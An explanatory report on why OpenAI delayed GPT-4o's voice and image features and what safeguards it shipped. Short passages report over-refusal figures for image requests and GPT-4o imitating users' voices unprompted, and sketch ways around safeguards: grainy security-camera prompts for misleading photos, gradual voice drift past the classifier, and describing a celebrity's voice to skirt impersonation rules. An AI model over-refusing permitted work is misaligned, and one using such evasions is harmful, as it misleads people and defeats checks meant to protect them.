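OpenAI could have avoided a public delay by showing the feature later. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI*, reported that OpenAI scheduled the demonstration for 13 May because Google was about to present new AI features at its developer conference on the 14th. Their anonymous sources included current and former employees. One source said that teams had only nine days for safety assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day to finish. The source also said that safety staff pleaded with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, for more time, but she told them the date could not change. OpenAI denied this account and said that only its own safety and readiness processes determined its release dates.

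The nine days can't have included all the testing, because outside red teamers had been working with early versions since March. The nine days also came before the release of the text version, when OpenAI was not yet giving customers the new voice. The report is mainly relevant here to OpenAI's promise of voice "in the coming weeks." If OpenAI chose the date based on Google's calendar, it probably made that promise without a firm idea of how long the remaining work would take, so the delay isn't surprising.

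### The statement of 25 June

OpenAI said it needed another month to "reach our bar to launch", in a statement that VentureBeat printed in full. It said it was, for example, "improving the model's ability to detect and refuse certain content". It also said it was working on the user experience and preparing its infrastructure "to scale to millions while maintaining real-time responses".

On 13 May, OpenAI had already listed safety, usability and infrastructure as its three areas of unfinished work, so it did not invent these reasons after missing its target. They were, however, broad enough to explain almost any delay.

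News coverage mostly emphasized the first reason. VentureBeat attributed the delay to the refusals alone, and IBJ's *OpenAI delays launch of voice assistant, citing safety testing* opened by saying that OpenAI needed more time for safety tests. Bloomberg's article covered both reasons under a headline about safety issues. In its statement, OpenAI didn't mention testing or rank the reasons. It said the exact timing depended on meeting a high bar for both safety and reliability.

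OpenAI did not specify what content it meant. The best clue is its announcement when the test began. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *OpenAI launches advanced Voice Mode to Plus users* reported that the company had added a system to block voices other than the presets and to prevent violent or copyrighted content.

The infrastructure reason is plausible because a one-second delay that few people would notice in a typed answer is an awkward pause in a spoken conversation. Uberti and Malkani report that when OpenAI tried out GPT-Live on real ChatGPT calls before its launch, one supporting component overloaded sooner than the company's tests had predicted, so requests piled up and the delays grew. Other faults appeared only in long calls or when people reconnected.

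GPT-Live is more demanding than Advanced Voice Mode because it has to process sound continuously, so its problems are only indirect evidence about the 2024 delay. The engineers say OpenAI had already rebuilt its voice infrastructure once, for ChatGPT's earlier voice feature and for the Realtime API, its voice interface for developers. They don't say when, so that rebuild may or may not have contributed to the test's delay.

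### What OpenAI did in the meantime

The safety work is better documented. Outside red teaming ran in four phases from early March to late June 2024. The first ten testers had single exchanges with an unfinished model, while the 65 in the last phase held real-time conversations with near-final versions through the iPhone app. OpenAI counted more than 70 outside experts on 13 May and more than 100 by August, so at least some of this work probably happened after the demonstration.

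The red teaming ended at about the time OpenAI announced the delay, so the extra month probably went into fixing what the testers had found, perhaps with more internal tests, rather than into another round of outside testing.

OpenAI also compared an early version of GPT-4o with the one it released. Correct refusals to identify a speaker by voice rose from 83% to 98%. Correct responses to questions about a speaker's traits, some of which the model should refuse and others answer cautiously, rose from 60% to 84%. The system card does not date the early version, so OpenAI could have made these improvements in April or in July.

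There are no comparable figures for infrastructure. In its June statement, OpenAI did not say how many conversations the system could handle at the time, or how far that was from what it needed. Different teams may also have done the two jobs at the same time, in which case only the slower job determined the date, and either could have been slower. Starting with few users fits both explanations, because it limits the damage from a bad answer and the load on the servers.

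### The dispute over "Sky"

Between the demonstration and the delay, OpenAI withdrew Sky, a ChatGPT voice that Scarlett Johansson thought sounded like her own. The demonstration had reminded some viewers of *Her*, a 2013 film in which a lonely man falls in love with an AI assistant voiced by Johansson. Altman had invited the comparison by referring to the film on X after the announcement, Quartz reported.

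OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024) gives the company's account. Its casting agency called for actors on 10 May 2023 and received more than 400 submissions. OpenAI chose five voices, which the actors recorded in June and July. Altman spoke to Johansson on 11 September about becoming a sixth voice, and she declined a week later. The five voices, including Sky, reached ChatGPT on 25 September. Altman asked her again on 10 May 2024, three days before the demonstration. OpenAI paused Sky on 19 May and said Sky was the natural voice of another professional actress, whom it would not name for privacy reasons.

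Johansson's account differs from OpenAI's in emphasis and in a few details. She recalled being asked to voice the system, rather than to be one of six voices, and said the second approach came two days before the demonstration. She also said that friends and family noticed the similarity. Gerut (2024), in *Scarlett Johansson said she was forced to hire legal counsel*, reported that Johansson found the voice "eerily similar" to hers, and that her lawyer had contacted Altman before OpenAI took it down. She attributed the withdrawal to legal pressure, while OpenAI presented it as a gesture of respect. Altman said the company never intended the voice to resemble hers, and apologized for not communicating better.

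The best independent evidence supports OpenAI's account of where the voice came from. According to IBJ, The Washington Post examined internal records, interviewed casting directors and the actor's agent, and found that OpenAI had hired someone other than Johansson to provide the audio. This makes it unlikely that the company copied recordings of her. It doesn't settle whether anyone at OpenAI liked Sky partly because it sounded like her, and Altman's reference to the film and his last-minute request make her suspicion understandable.

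No evidence links the Sky dispute to the delay. When OpenAI updated its account on 22 May, three days after pausing Sky, it still planned to start the voice test in the coming weeks, and it did not mention the dispute in its June statement. It also had four other voices to use, and had added five more by September, as Digital Trends reported. The dispute could have contributed indirectly, because OpenAI used samples of its chosen voices to train GPT-4o's speech, and dropping one late may have meant extra work. Beebom's *ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode Rolling Out with New UI, More Voices* (2024) places the controversy after the delays, but OpenAI had paused Sky five weeks before it announced the delay.

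## What was kept out of Advanced Voice Mode when it shipped?

OpenAI restricted several of GPT-4o's abilities when it released Advanced Voice Mode. The feature spoke only in a few preset voices. OpenAI trained or instructed it not to identify people by voice, guess a speaker's intelligence or religion, or sing, and it blocked requests for erotic or violent speech. The GPT-4o system card of August 2024 describes these restrictions.

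### Speaking in someone else's voice

GPT-4o can imitate a voice from a short clip. A criminal could use this to pose as someone's relative on the phone, and a propagandist could fake a politician's speech. OpenAI gave the example of a user who uploads a recording of someone and asks GPT-4o for a speech in that person's voice.

OpenAI could not simply remove the ability, because Advanced Voice Mode depends on it. Before the user's first words, the model receives a system message, which contains OpenAI's instructions and, in voice mode, a sample of the chosen preset voice. GPT-4o then talks in that voice. OpenAI kept the choice of sample from users, and it enforced this in several steps:

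1. The user picks one of the preset voices.
2. In post-training, OpenAI gave the model example conversations in which the ideal answer always used the voice from the system message. This taught GPT-4o to keep its assigned voice, whatever other voices it heard.
3. While GPT-4o is producing a reply, a separate classifier compares the sound with the preset.
4. If the two do not match, the system blocks the audio and ends the conversation.

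The last two steps are there because training sometimes fails. In testing, GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user without being asked, as in the recording with the sudden "No!" OpenAI called these cases rare and linked some of them to short, often inaudible messages, which users send by accident when they cough or when there is a lot of background noise, such as while driving. Live conversation also has more turns than typed chat, and more of them are cut short or garbled.

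The triggers suggest an explanation, though OpenAI reported only the correlation. A model that has learned to continue recordings of conversations can continue either speaker's part. If the user says almost nothing, the model may continue the user's part, in the user's voice, instead of replying.

Futurism compared the problem to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a model's input. The comparison fits deliberate attempts to change the model's voice better than accidental triggers such as coughs. Futurism also quoted an outside reader of the card who thought nobody could trick the model into using an unapproved voice, because OpenAI had "a really robust brute force protection in place". There is good reason for this optimism, because the classifier checks only the sound, so a user who prompts GPT-4o to change its voice still has to get past it.

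### What the classifier's scores mean

OpenAI reported that in English the classifier had a recall (the share of real voice changes it catches) of 1.0 and a precision (the share of its alarms that are correct) of 0.96.

If a test includes 1,000 conversations in which the voice changes, the classifier catches all of them, because its recall is 1.0. Its precision is 0.96, meaning 96% of its alarms are correct, so it raises 1,000 ÷ 0.96, or about 1,042, alarms, of which 42 are false. In other languages precision was 0.95, which gives about 53 false alarms for the same 1,000 catches.

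The number of false alarms in real use could be very different, because it depends on how often the voice changes. If OpenAI's test had as many normal conversations as faulty ones, 42 false alarms in 1,000 normal conversations would be a rate of 4.2%. At that rate, if the voice changed in only 100 of a million real conversations, the classifier would catch all 100 but would also wrongly cut off nearly 42,000 people. Users would not tolerate that for long, so the test probably had many more normal conversations than faulty ones, and the true rate is probably much lower. OpenAI did not give the makeup of the test set, so the rate can't be calculated from precision alone. The company did acknowledge that it was disconnecting more conversations than necessary when people spoke languages other than English, and called this a problem of quality and usability.

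There is also reason to be cautious about the perfect recall. The test clips included other preset voices, voices the model had copied from the prompt, and various human voices. OpenAI counted only "meaningful" deviations, without defining the word, and did not report how many clips it used. If there were 300 and the classifier caught them all, the true miss rate could still be around 1%.

OpenAI concluded that the remaining risk was minimal, which seems right for accidental imitation. If the voice changes by accident in one conversation in 10,000 and the classifier misses 1% of those changes, one conversation in a million has an undetected change. The evidence is weaker for deliberate attacks, because the clips OpenAI listed do not include attempts to fool the classifier, for example by making the voice drift gradually from the preset.

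### Who is speaking, and what their voice gives away

A stranger could use a model that recognizes voices to find out who is talking in a private recording, or to help monitor many people's calls. OpenAI was concerned about private individuals and about obscure recordings of public figures. It trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by their voices, as it had trained GPT-4 with vision to refuse to identify them by their faces, but the rule for voices has more exceptions.

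GPT-4o is allowed to identify people from the words in a recording, but not from the sound of a voice. If a speaker gives their own name, the model can repeat it. OpenAI also wanted it to recognize famous quotations, so it should attribute "four score and seven years ago" to Abraham Lincoln even when someone else says it. If a celebrity reads out an ordinary sentence, GPT-4o should refuse to say who is talking.

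Because of the exceptions, OpenAI had to test for two kinds of mistake: answering requests the model should refuse and refusing requests it should answer. The released model correctly refused 98% of the requests it should have refused. It answered 83% of those it should have answered, up from 70% in the early version, but still refused about one in six. OpenAI accepted that some requests involving quotations would be wrongly refused in return for privacy, which seems a reasonable trade. The test is also more complete than the 2023 one for faces, which did not measure excessive refusals.

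OpenAI divided questions about a speaker's traits into two groups. The first covered race, occupation, religion, politics, personality, intelligence, appearance, gender identity, sexual preference and criminal history. OpenAI counted guesses about these as ungrounded inferences, because sound alone can't establish them, and GPT-4o should refuse to make them. The second covered accent and nationality, sensitive traits that a recording might plausibly reveal. For these the model should give a hedged answer, for example that someone sounds as if they have a British accent. The rule for this second group is more permissive than the one for photographs.

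Inferring traits from a person's voice risks biased guesses, surveillance and worse service for people with certain voices. The released model responded correctly 84% of the time. The remaining 16% could be mostly guesses about traits such as intelligence, which OpenAI wanted to prevent, or mostly refusals to describe things like accents, which are just unhelpful. The line between acceptable and unacceptable inferences is also debatable. An accent is evidence of where someone learned to speak, but many people with British accents aren't British.

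OpenAI also checked whether the model treated people differently because of their accents. In an English-only test, it compared three preset voices with 27 voices of speakers from many countries. GPT-4o did slightly worse on general knowledge and common sense with the 27 voices, but the difference was not statistically significant, and its refusals did not vary with the voice.

### Music and forbidden speech

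A model trained on recordings might reproduce a copyrighted song. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests for copyrighted audio, adapted some of its text filters to spoken conversation, and built new filters to detect and block music in the output. For the alpha, it also instructed the model not to sing at all.

The ban on singing is much broader than the copyright risk, since it covers a lullaby a parent has just made up as well as a recent hit. It is also the easiest limit in the card to lift, because OpenAI only has to delete an instruction. The company mentioned the ban only in connection with the alpha. OpenAI gave no results for any of the copyright safeguards but said it intended to track how well they worked.

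For other forbidden speech, such as spoken instructions for a crime, OpenAI relied mostly on the refusals that had carried over from text. Its text filter also checked transcripts of what the user and GPT-4o said, and blocked the reply for certain severe kinds of content. In OpenAI's safety tests, GPT-4o refused 18% of harmless spoken requests and 19% of harmless written ones according to the PDF of the system card, or 9% and 11% according to the web version. Speech was no more restrictive than text in either version.

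OpenAI was stricter about erotic and violent content in speech than in text, because hearing it can affect people more than reading it. A text filter checks a transcript of the user's request and blocks the reply if the user asks for such content. Transcripts don't capture moans, screams or gunshots, and OpenAI conceded in a footnote that it had not designed these safeguards for such sounds. It had "some evidence" that GPT-4o refused to make sound effects in general. It reported no separate score for erotic and violent speech.

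### Persuasion by voice

Red teamers got GPT-4o to repeat false information aloud and to produce conspiracy theories. Text models have the same weakness, but the testers worried that people might find the claims more convincing in an emotional voice. OpenAI ran persuasion experiments with both text and voice and rated the risk against thresholds it had set in advance.

In the text experiment, participants gave their opinions on political topics such as abortion, the minimum wage and immigration after reading an article by GPT-4o or talking to a GPT-4o chatbot. OpenAI compared the effects with those of articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was not more persuasive than the human articles overall, but it was in three of twelve comparisons. This put text just above the threshold for medium risk.

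The voice experiment had more than 3,800 participants, all from US states where three election forecasters considered the Senate race safe. Some listened to a recorded clip made by GPT-4o or a person, and others talked with GPT-4o or another person. OpenAI measured how much their party preferences changed in a hypothetical choice, then asked again a week later. After the second survey, participants heard clips that argued for the other side.

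| What participants heard | Immediate effect | Effect after one week |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o | 5.74% | 0.82% |
| Conversation with a person | 8.85% | 1.78% |
| Clip by GPT-4o | 6.08% | −0.72% |
| Clip by a person | 7.82% | 1.19% |

Conversations with GPT-4o changed people's opinions 65% as much as conversations with humans did, and its audio clips changed them 78% as much as human recordings. Most of the effect disappeared within a week in every group. OpenAI rated the risk of persuasion by voice as low.

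After the first experiment, OpenAI switched from measuring opinions on issues to measuring preferences between parties, so the two ratings don't show that GPT-4o is less persuasive when it speaks than when it writes. The comparison with humans also leaves out scale. GPT-4o can talk to thousands of voters at once, so even 65% of a campaign volunteer's effect on each voter could matter a great deal if it lasted. The one-week results are therefore more reassuring than the comparison with humans.

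The experiment also tested GPT-4o only as an unfamiliar speaker, so the low rating doesn't cover the imitation of familiar voices that OpenAI's limit on voices was meant to prevent. People might react very differently to a political message in the voice of their daughter or a senator they admire.

OpenAI had little reason to hold voice back over the risk of persuasion, because text was rated riskier and customers had been using it since May.

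### Emotional reliance

OpenAI also worried that people would become attached to a model that sounds human. In early tests, some users talked to GPT-4o as if they had a bond with it, saying things like "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these cases looked harmless but wanted to know what would happen over longer periods.

OpenAI thought talking to GPT-4o might help lonely people, but might also reduce their need for human company and affect healthy relationships. It also thought that users, who can interrupt the model at any time, might start interrupting people too. A model that remembers personal details could, in its view, be more useful but also harder to give up. OpenAI proposed further research, but emotional reliance, unlike the other risks in this section, had no safeguard or score in the card.

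OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers GPT-Live, the successor to Advanced Voice Mode, and includes emotional reliance among its safety test categories. In one test, which used real recordings from users who had agreed to share them, GPT-Live-1, the larger of the two new models, scored 0.82 on emotional reliance, compared with 0.88 for the older model.

The difference on emotional reliance was not statistically significant, but OpenAI had built the test around cases where the older model had not responded ideally, which ought to favor the newer one. In most other categories GPT-Live did as well or better, sometimes much better. The Batch's *AI Overviews Land Google In Hot Water* reported that in the harder of OpenAI's tests, GPT-Live-1 scored 98% on self-harm and the older model 72%. The lack of progress on emotional reliance stands out against these gains. On a second set of prompts,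 which OpenAI wrote and converted to speech, GPT-Live matched or beat the older model in every category.

These tests grade the model's replies, so they can't show whether people who talk to ChatGPT every day become lonelier or more dependent, the question OpenAI raised in 2024. Answering it requires following users over time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026) announced longer-term measurement and monitoring of emotional reliance, building on the company's earlier research into emotional use of ChatGPT and well-being. By then, more than 150 million people a week were talking to ChatGPT through voice or dictation, so even a small effect would involve many people.

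### Voice Engine

OpenAI had faced the problem of voice imitation before, with Voice Engine, a text-to-speech model it developed in late 2022. The model learned from recordings paired with transcripts to predict the sounds a speaker is likely to make for a given text. To copy a new speaker, it needs 15 seconds of their speech and a transcript of it, but no extra training. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains that the model starts with random noise and removes the noise step by step until the result sounds like that speaker reading new text.

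Customers had been hearing Voice Engine for months before OpenAI announced it. It provided the voices for ChatGPT's first voice mode from September 2023, and in November OpenAI gave developers six preset voices, each based on a 15-second sample from a professional actor. This is a very clear case of feature-level withholding, because OpenAI was already selling the model but did not let developers use its most striking ability, which was creating a voice from a sample they supplied.

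OpenAI came close to releasing voice cloning in March 2024. According to BGR, which relayed reporting by TechCrunch, OpenAI planned to open the feature to developers on 7 March under the name Custom Voices and had already set prices. Access would go first to 100 developers whose apps had a social benefit or used the technology in innovative and responsible ways. The Japan Times (2024) reported that OpenAI had told journalists about a plan for up to 100 developers, then cut it back after hearing from policymakers, industry experts, educators and creative workers. About ten developers had access when OpenAI announced the technology on 29 March.

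The product already had a name, a price and a launch date, which is good evidence that OpenAI gave something up by holding it back. It was also a bad time for a launch. Fortune (2024) noted that New Hampshire was investigating robocalls that had used a fake Joe Biden voice to reach thousands of voters just before the state's presidential primary. But several startups were already selling voice cloning, so OpenAI's decision kept the technology only from its own customers.

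Selected partners could use the model in ways that other customers could not. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) describes a video service that translated speech into other languages while keeping the speaker's voice, and an app that gave people who cannot speak a voice that did not sound robotic. Doctors at the Norman Prince Neurosciences Institute in Rhode Island used the model to recreate the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumor, using a video she had made for a school project.

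Partners had to get explicit consent from the original speaker and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. They could not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI monitored how partners used the model and watermarked the audio with a hidden signal that software can use to trace it back to the model.

OpenAI also said that anyone who widely releases such technology should verify that the original speaker is knowingly adding their voice, and should keep a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people. It urged banks to stop using customers' voices as a security check. In June 2024, two months before the system card appeared, OpenAI cited its caution with Voice Engine when it promised to restrict GPT-4o to preset voices.

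### Custom voices and the models of 2026

Voice Engine's cloning ability was still not generally available a year after the announcement, BGR reported. Developers got custom voices on 15 December 2025, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, 21 months after the original launch date. They came with newer speech models, under the name OpenAI had planned to use in 2024. In *Updates for developers building with voice*, Salama (2025) called this "broader access" and said OpenAI was limiting custom voices to eligible customers to keep their use safe.

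By late 2026, there were three ways to get a voice from OpenAI:

| Source of the voice | Who can use it | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's presets | ChatGPT users and developers | OpenAI chooses the voices |
| A written description | All API customers | Rules against imitation |
| A recording of a person | Eligible API customers, through the sales team | Recorded consent from the speaker |

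To copy a person's voice, a developer needs two recordings. In one, the speaker reads a fixed sentence stating that they own the voice and consent to OpenAI using it. The other is a sample of their speech, up to 60 seconds long. OpenAI rejects the request if the wording differs from the script or the two voices do not match. Each organization can create at most 20 voices this way.

The consent sentence implements OpenAI's first condition from 2024. It stops someone from uploading just any clip of a celebrity, because the celebrity probably never recorded that sentence. It might not stop someone who first fakes the sentence with another company's cloning tool. OpenAI also chooses which customers are eligible, which is a second barrier against that. The instructions for developers do not mention the no-go list, although OpenAI could be using one without saying so.

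Voices created from written descriptions have far fewer restrictions. OpenAI made them available to all API customers on 16 October 2026, for use with GPT-Live. A developer describes an accent, age, pitch and texture, and the model creates the voice without requiring a recording or consent. OpenAI forbids children's voices and asks developers not to request imitations of named people, public figures or fictional characters.

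ChatGPT itself still follows the 2024 rule. GPT-Live launched there with nine predefined voices and, according to OpenAI, safeguards that prevent it from imitating a real person. Red teamers tested the models without any external filters, and OpenAI reported that voice cloning and impersonation were among the areas where the models already complied with its policies by default. If so, training now prevents much of what GPT-4o needed a classifier to catch, but the system card gives no figures for comparison. On 31 July 2026, OpenAI also began watermarking GPT-Live's audio in both ChatGPT and the API.

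OpenAI has mostly dropped the preset-voice rule for developers, and what remains protects people more from voices cloned from their recordings than from soundalikes. A developer who wanted a voice like Scarlett Johansson's could describe a warm, slightly husky American woman, without naming anyone, and adjust the description until the result was close. That would break OpenAI's rule against impersonation, but a consent check can't catch it because no one's recording is used.

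## Why did GPT-4o's image output take ten months, and what limits came with it?

OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o's image output on 13 May 2024, the same day as live voice, but didn't release it until 25 March 2025. Most paying customers had gotten voice six months earlier. OpenAI never gave an official reason for the wait. The main reasons seem to have been quality and the priority given to other products, though safety work probably took some of the time. The rules at release were mostly looser than those for DALL·E 3, the image model that GPT-4o replaced, but OpenAI added restrictions for photographs of children.

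### One model instead of two

In 2024, ChatGPT used two models to make each picture. The chat model wrote a detailed description, and DALL·E 3, a diffusion model that works by removing noise as Voice Engine does, turned it into an image. Lambert (2025) explained in *GPT-4o's images and lessons from native input-output multimodality* that uploaded pictures didn't really work as inputs because the two models could not share their internal representations of an image. The split also caused errors that were hard to trace to either model, such as drawing elephants when a user had asked for none.

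GPT-4o produces the picture itself. It is autoregressive, meaning that it predicts each token from all the tokens before it, so the probability of a whole sequence is

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

The tokens in the formula don't have to be pieces of words. If some stand for patches of an image, the model can output a picture, and each patch can depend on the user's words, any photo in the conversation and the patches the model has already produced.

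OpenAI has confirmed little beyond this. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the safety report published on release day, calls the image generator autoregressive. A sample picture in the launch announcement, *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), imitates a photo of a whiteboard on which a woman has drawn a path from tokens to a transformer (the type of network behind most language models), then to diffusion, then to pixels. If GPT-4o works this way, diffusion still does the last step. Lambert similarly guessed that the model lays out a rough image patch by patch and a diffusion model finishes it.

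OpenAI said native image output brought new risks because the model could transform uploaded images, make pictures that pass for photographs, and follow detailed instructions, including for text and diagrams.

Editing uploaded photos matters most for people who aren't famous. Nobody can describe a stranger's face in words well enough for DALL·E 3 to produce a likeness, but GPT-4o can work from a photo of the stranger. On launch day, the programmer Simon Willison uploaded a selfie and asked the model to add a bear. In *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's, Willison (2025) reports that the model garbled the text on his T-shirt and added a second earbud, but he found the result "very clearly me". Anyone with a photo of a colleague could use the same method to put the colleague in a harmful image.

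Photorealism makes a misleading picture believable. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that red teamers who asked the model for misleading photos often got a refusal or an unconvincing image, though they could sometimes get around this by asking for grainy security-camera footage. Accurate text and diagrams make infographics more useful, and might do the same for instructions for making a weapon.

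### From the first pictures to the release

Within days of the May announcement, OpenAI president Greg Brockman shared an image made by GPT-4o. HotHardware's *OpenAI President Shares The First Image Created By GPT-4o* described a man in an OpenAI T-shirt writing on a chalkboard under the heading "Transfer between Modalities", with clear and correct text. The Decoder reported that image and audio output were still going through red teaming and other safety tests, and that OpenAI would phase them in over the coming months. OpenAI planned from the start to release audio before images, and gave no date for images.

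When Altman and other executives answered questions on Reddit in October 2024, one user asked when the next text-to-image model was coming, since DALL·E 3 was "kind of outdated". Altman replied that the next update would be worth the wait but that OpenAI had no release plan yet, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman and OpenAI executives outline future plans in Reddit AMA*. McKay's *Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s Reddit AMA* reports that Kevin Weil, the chief product officer, also promised that DALL·E's successor would be "worth the wait" in another Reddit session in early 2025. By then OpenAI had been showing pictures from that successor for more than eight months.

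Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4o's image output, Google opened a similar feature to the public in AI Studio, its site for developers, with an experimental version of its Gemini 2 Flash model. OpenAI followed on 25 March, 316 days after the demonstration.

### What could have taken so long

On launch day, VentureBeat wrote that OpenAI's reasons for holding the feature back "still remain unknown publicly", and five days later Lambert saw no clear signs of them either. OpenAI came closest to an explanation in May 2024, when it said it still had to work on infrastructure, usability and safety. That statement covered speech as well as images, and OpenAI never updated it for images.

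OpenAI was more forthcoming about the delay to Sora, its video generator. At the October session, a user asked whether safety or the demand for computing power was holding it up. Weil replied that the company needed to perfect the model, get "safety/impersonation/other things right" and scale up its computing capacity, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says new AI model is taking a while*. These reasons could equally apply to images, though Weil was talking only about Sora.

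The best direct evidence about the delay concerns image quality. Gabriel Goh, the project's lead researcher, told The Wall Street Journal that the improvement came from a year of work with human trainers, who marked typos and malformed hands and faces in AI-generated pictures (reported in ETCentric's *OpenAI Delivers Native GPT-4o Image Generator to ChatGPT*, 2025). A year before the release was roughly March 2024, so the training probably began around the time of the demonstration and continued through most of the wait. OpenAI also credited "aggressive post-training" in its announcement.

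The good pictures from May 2024 show only that the model could sometimes produce them. For the launch, OpenAI remade Brockman's chalkboard scene with a whiteboard and labeled the new picture "Best of 8", meaning someone had chosen it from eight attempts. It labeled two other examples as the best of about 16. If the finished model needed that many tries for a showcase, the version from May 2024 may have needed many more, and ordinary users would have seen the failures.

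Computing capacity and priorities probably mattered as well. In October, Altman wrote that OpenAI could not "ship as many things in parallel as we'd like to" and faced hard decisions about how to divide its computing power. The company was prioritizing o1, its first reasoning model (a model that works through a problem before answering), and o1's successors. Altman was answering a question about GPT-5, but a shortage of computing power affects every product, and a GPT-4o picture could take up to a minute to produce. Still, OpenAI turned out not to have enough capacity for everyone when it released the feature, so ample capacity can't have been a condition for release.

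There is some evidence that safety work contributed to the delay. Outside testers had finished testing image output by June 2024, so OpenAI knew about many of the problems nine months before the release. Some of the safeguards it later used did not exist then. One is a reasoning model that checks finished pictures, and OpenAI did not release its first reasoning model until September 2024. Another is a classifier that detects children in uploaded photos, which OpenAI adapted from one built for Sora.

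However, if only these safeguards had been missing, OpenAI could have released the feature sooner with DALL·E 3's stricter rules and photo editing switched off, then relaxed those limits later. It had done something similar with GPT-4 with vision. The delay suggests that the pictures weren't good enough yet, or that OpenAI was in no hurry.

Google's release might explain why the wait ended when it did, but the only evidence for this is the order of events. The file names of several launch examples include timestamps from the morning of 24 March, so OpenAI was still preparing the announcement the day before the launch. That is consistent with a rushed response to a competitor, but also with most ordinary product launches.

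### The safeguards

A request for a picture had to pass three checks, which OpenAI described in the addendum:

1. The chat model reads the request and can refuse to start the image tool. OpenAI taught it these refusals in post-training.
2. Classifiers check the text and any uploaded images, and block the tool if they find a violation.
3. After the model has made the picture, more classifiers and the reasoning model examine it, and can block it before the user sees it.

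OpenAI applied stricter versions of these checks to users it believed were under 18.

DALL·E 3 had similar checks, plus one that doesn't work with GPT-4o. ChatGPT rewrote every request before passing it to DALL·E 3, so it could remove a person's name. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT changed "Kim Jong-un on a beach in Hawaii" to "a political leader on a beach in Hawaii". GPT-4o generates images itself, with no separate image model to withhold the name from, so OpenAI has to block either the request or the resulting image.

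OpenAI measured how often unsafe pictures reached the user and how often the system refused acceptable requests. It ran the tests first with only the two blocking steps, then with the chat model's refusals added. OpenAI reported success rates, and the table converts these to failure rates.

| Source of the prompts | Safeguards | Unsafe pictures | Acceptable requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside red teamers | Blocking only | 4.5% | 5.9% |
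| Outside red teamers | Blocking and chat refusals | 2.9% | 14.4% |
| Automated red teaming | Blocking only | 3.1% | 10.1% |
| Automated red teaming | Blocking and chat refusals | 2.5% | 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | Blocking only | 7.1% | 0.4% |
| Real-world scenarios | Blocking and chat refusals | 6.8% | 0.7% |

The chat model's refusals look expensive. On the red teamers' prompts, they reduced unsafe pictures by 1.6 percentage points and increased wrongful refusals by 8.5. The trade was starker for violent, abusive and hateful images, where unsafe pictures fell from 8.6% to 4.8% but wrongful refusals rose from 8.3% to 20.5%. A user with a legitimate but dark request, such as a battle scene for a history lesson, could easily have been among that fifth. (These prompts were adversarial or close to the line, so ordinary users would have met far fewer refusals.)

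Surprisingly, the real-world prompts led to unsafe pictures more than twice as often as red teamers' attacks did. OpenAI did not explain the difference. It said it wanted these prompts to represent actual use, but also that it drew them from across its safety categories, so they can't be a random sample of what people ask for. The results therefore don't show that 7% of all ChatGPT's pictures broke the rules.

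Some of the smaller results deserve little weight. OpenAI reported a safety score of 0.999 for instructions for illicit activities, based on only 25 prompts from human red teamers. If each prompt had been scored pass or fail, the score could not have fallen between 0.96 and 1, so OpenAI must have averaged something it did not describe, perhaps repeated runs.

OpenAI also measured the gender and race of the people the models drew when a prompt didn't specify them. For prompts about one person, such as "a doctor", DALL·E 3 drew men 86% of the time and people classed as white 90% of the time, compared with 79% and 67% for GPT-4o. OpenAI separately tested whether the models avoided adding diversity where it would be historically inaccurate, as in pictures of America's founding fathers. GPT-4o got 97% of these right and DALL·E 3 got 92%. Willison suspected that OpenAI had added this test because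 of Google's embarrassment with Gemini, which had drawn multiracial founding fathers.

OpenAI attached C2PA metadata, an industry-standard record of where a file came from, to each picture. The record helps a newspaper that receives the original file, but a screenshot doesn't keep it. OpenAI also built an internal search tool to help determine whether a picture came from its model, but outsiders couldn't use it.

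### What users could now draw

| Subject | DALL·E 3, October 2023 | GPT-4o, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Adult public figures | Not allowed | Allowed unless the person opts out |
| Styles of living artists | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Uploaded photos of children | No photo editing | No editing |
| New photorealistic images of children | No special rule in the card | Allowed within the other rules |
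| Hateful symbols | Some removed from the training data | Allowed in critical, educational or neutral contexts |

The change for public figures was the largest. DALL·E 3 used refusals, a list of blocked names, rewritten prompts and an output classifier to keep them out of its pictures. When OpenAI tested 500 synthetic requests for public figures, 2.5% of the images from an early version contained one, and none from the launch version did. In another 500 prompts, taken from early users' requests, 0.7% still led to a picture of a public figure. The system refused 62.8% of those prompts outright, although they asked for public figures less explicitly than the synthetic ones, so the rule probably blocked many harmless pictures.

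OpenAI used GPT-4 with vision and human reviewers to check whose faces were in the pictures. It published this on 3 October 2023, eight days after it began releasing to customers a version of the same model trained not to name faces. The ability to name faces, which OpenAI considered too risky for the public, was evidently useful for enforcing another restriction.

The opt-out in the new rule raises a similar problem. If a senator opts out, the system can easily block prompts that include the senator's name. It is harder to block a description that avoids the name, or an uploaded photo, which requires recognizing the senator's face. OpenAI did not explain how it would handle either. The rules against sexual, violent and hateful images still gave some protection to adult public figures who did not opt out, and OpenAI tried to block all photorealistic images of public figures who were minors.

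For artists, OpenAI kept its 2023 rule and called this a conservative approach. The 2023 rule had been stricter in practice than its wording. The Decoder published ChatGPT's instructions for DALL·E 3, which ruled out any artist whose last work was less than 100 years old. This excluded Picasso, who died in 1973, but allowed Van Gogh. ChatGPT was told to replace an excluded artist's name with three adjectives and an artistic movement. The 2025 rule mentions only living artists and doesn't cover studios. The style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli became the most popular of the launch week, although its co-founder Hayao Miyazaki is alive and the style is largely his.

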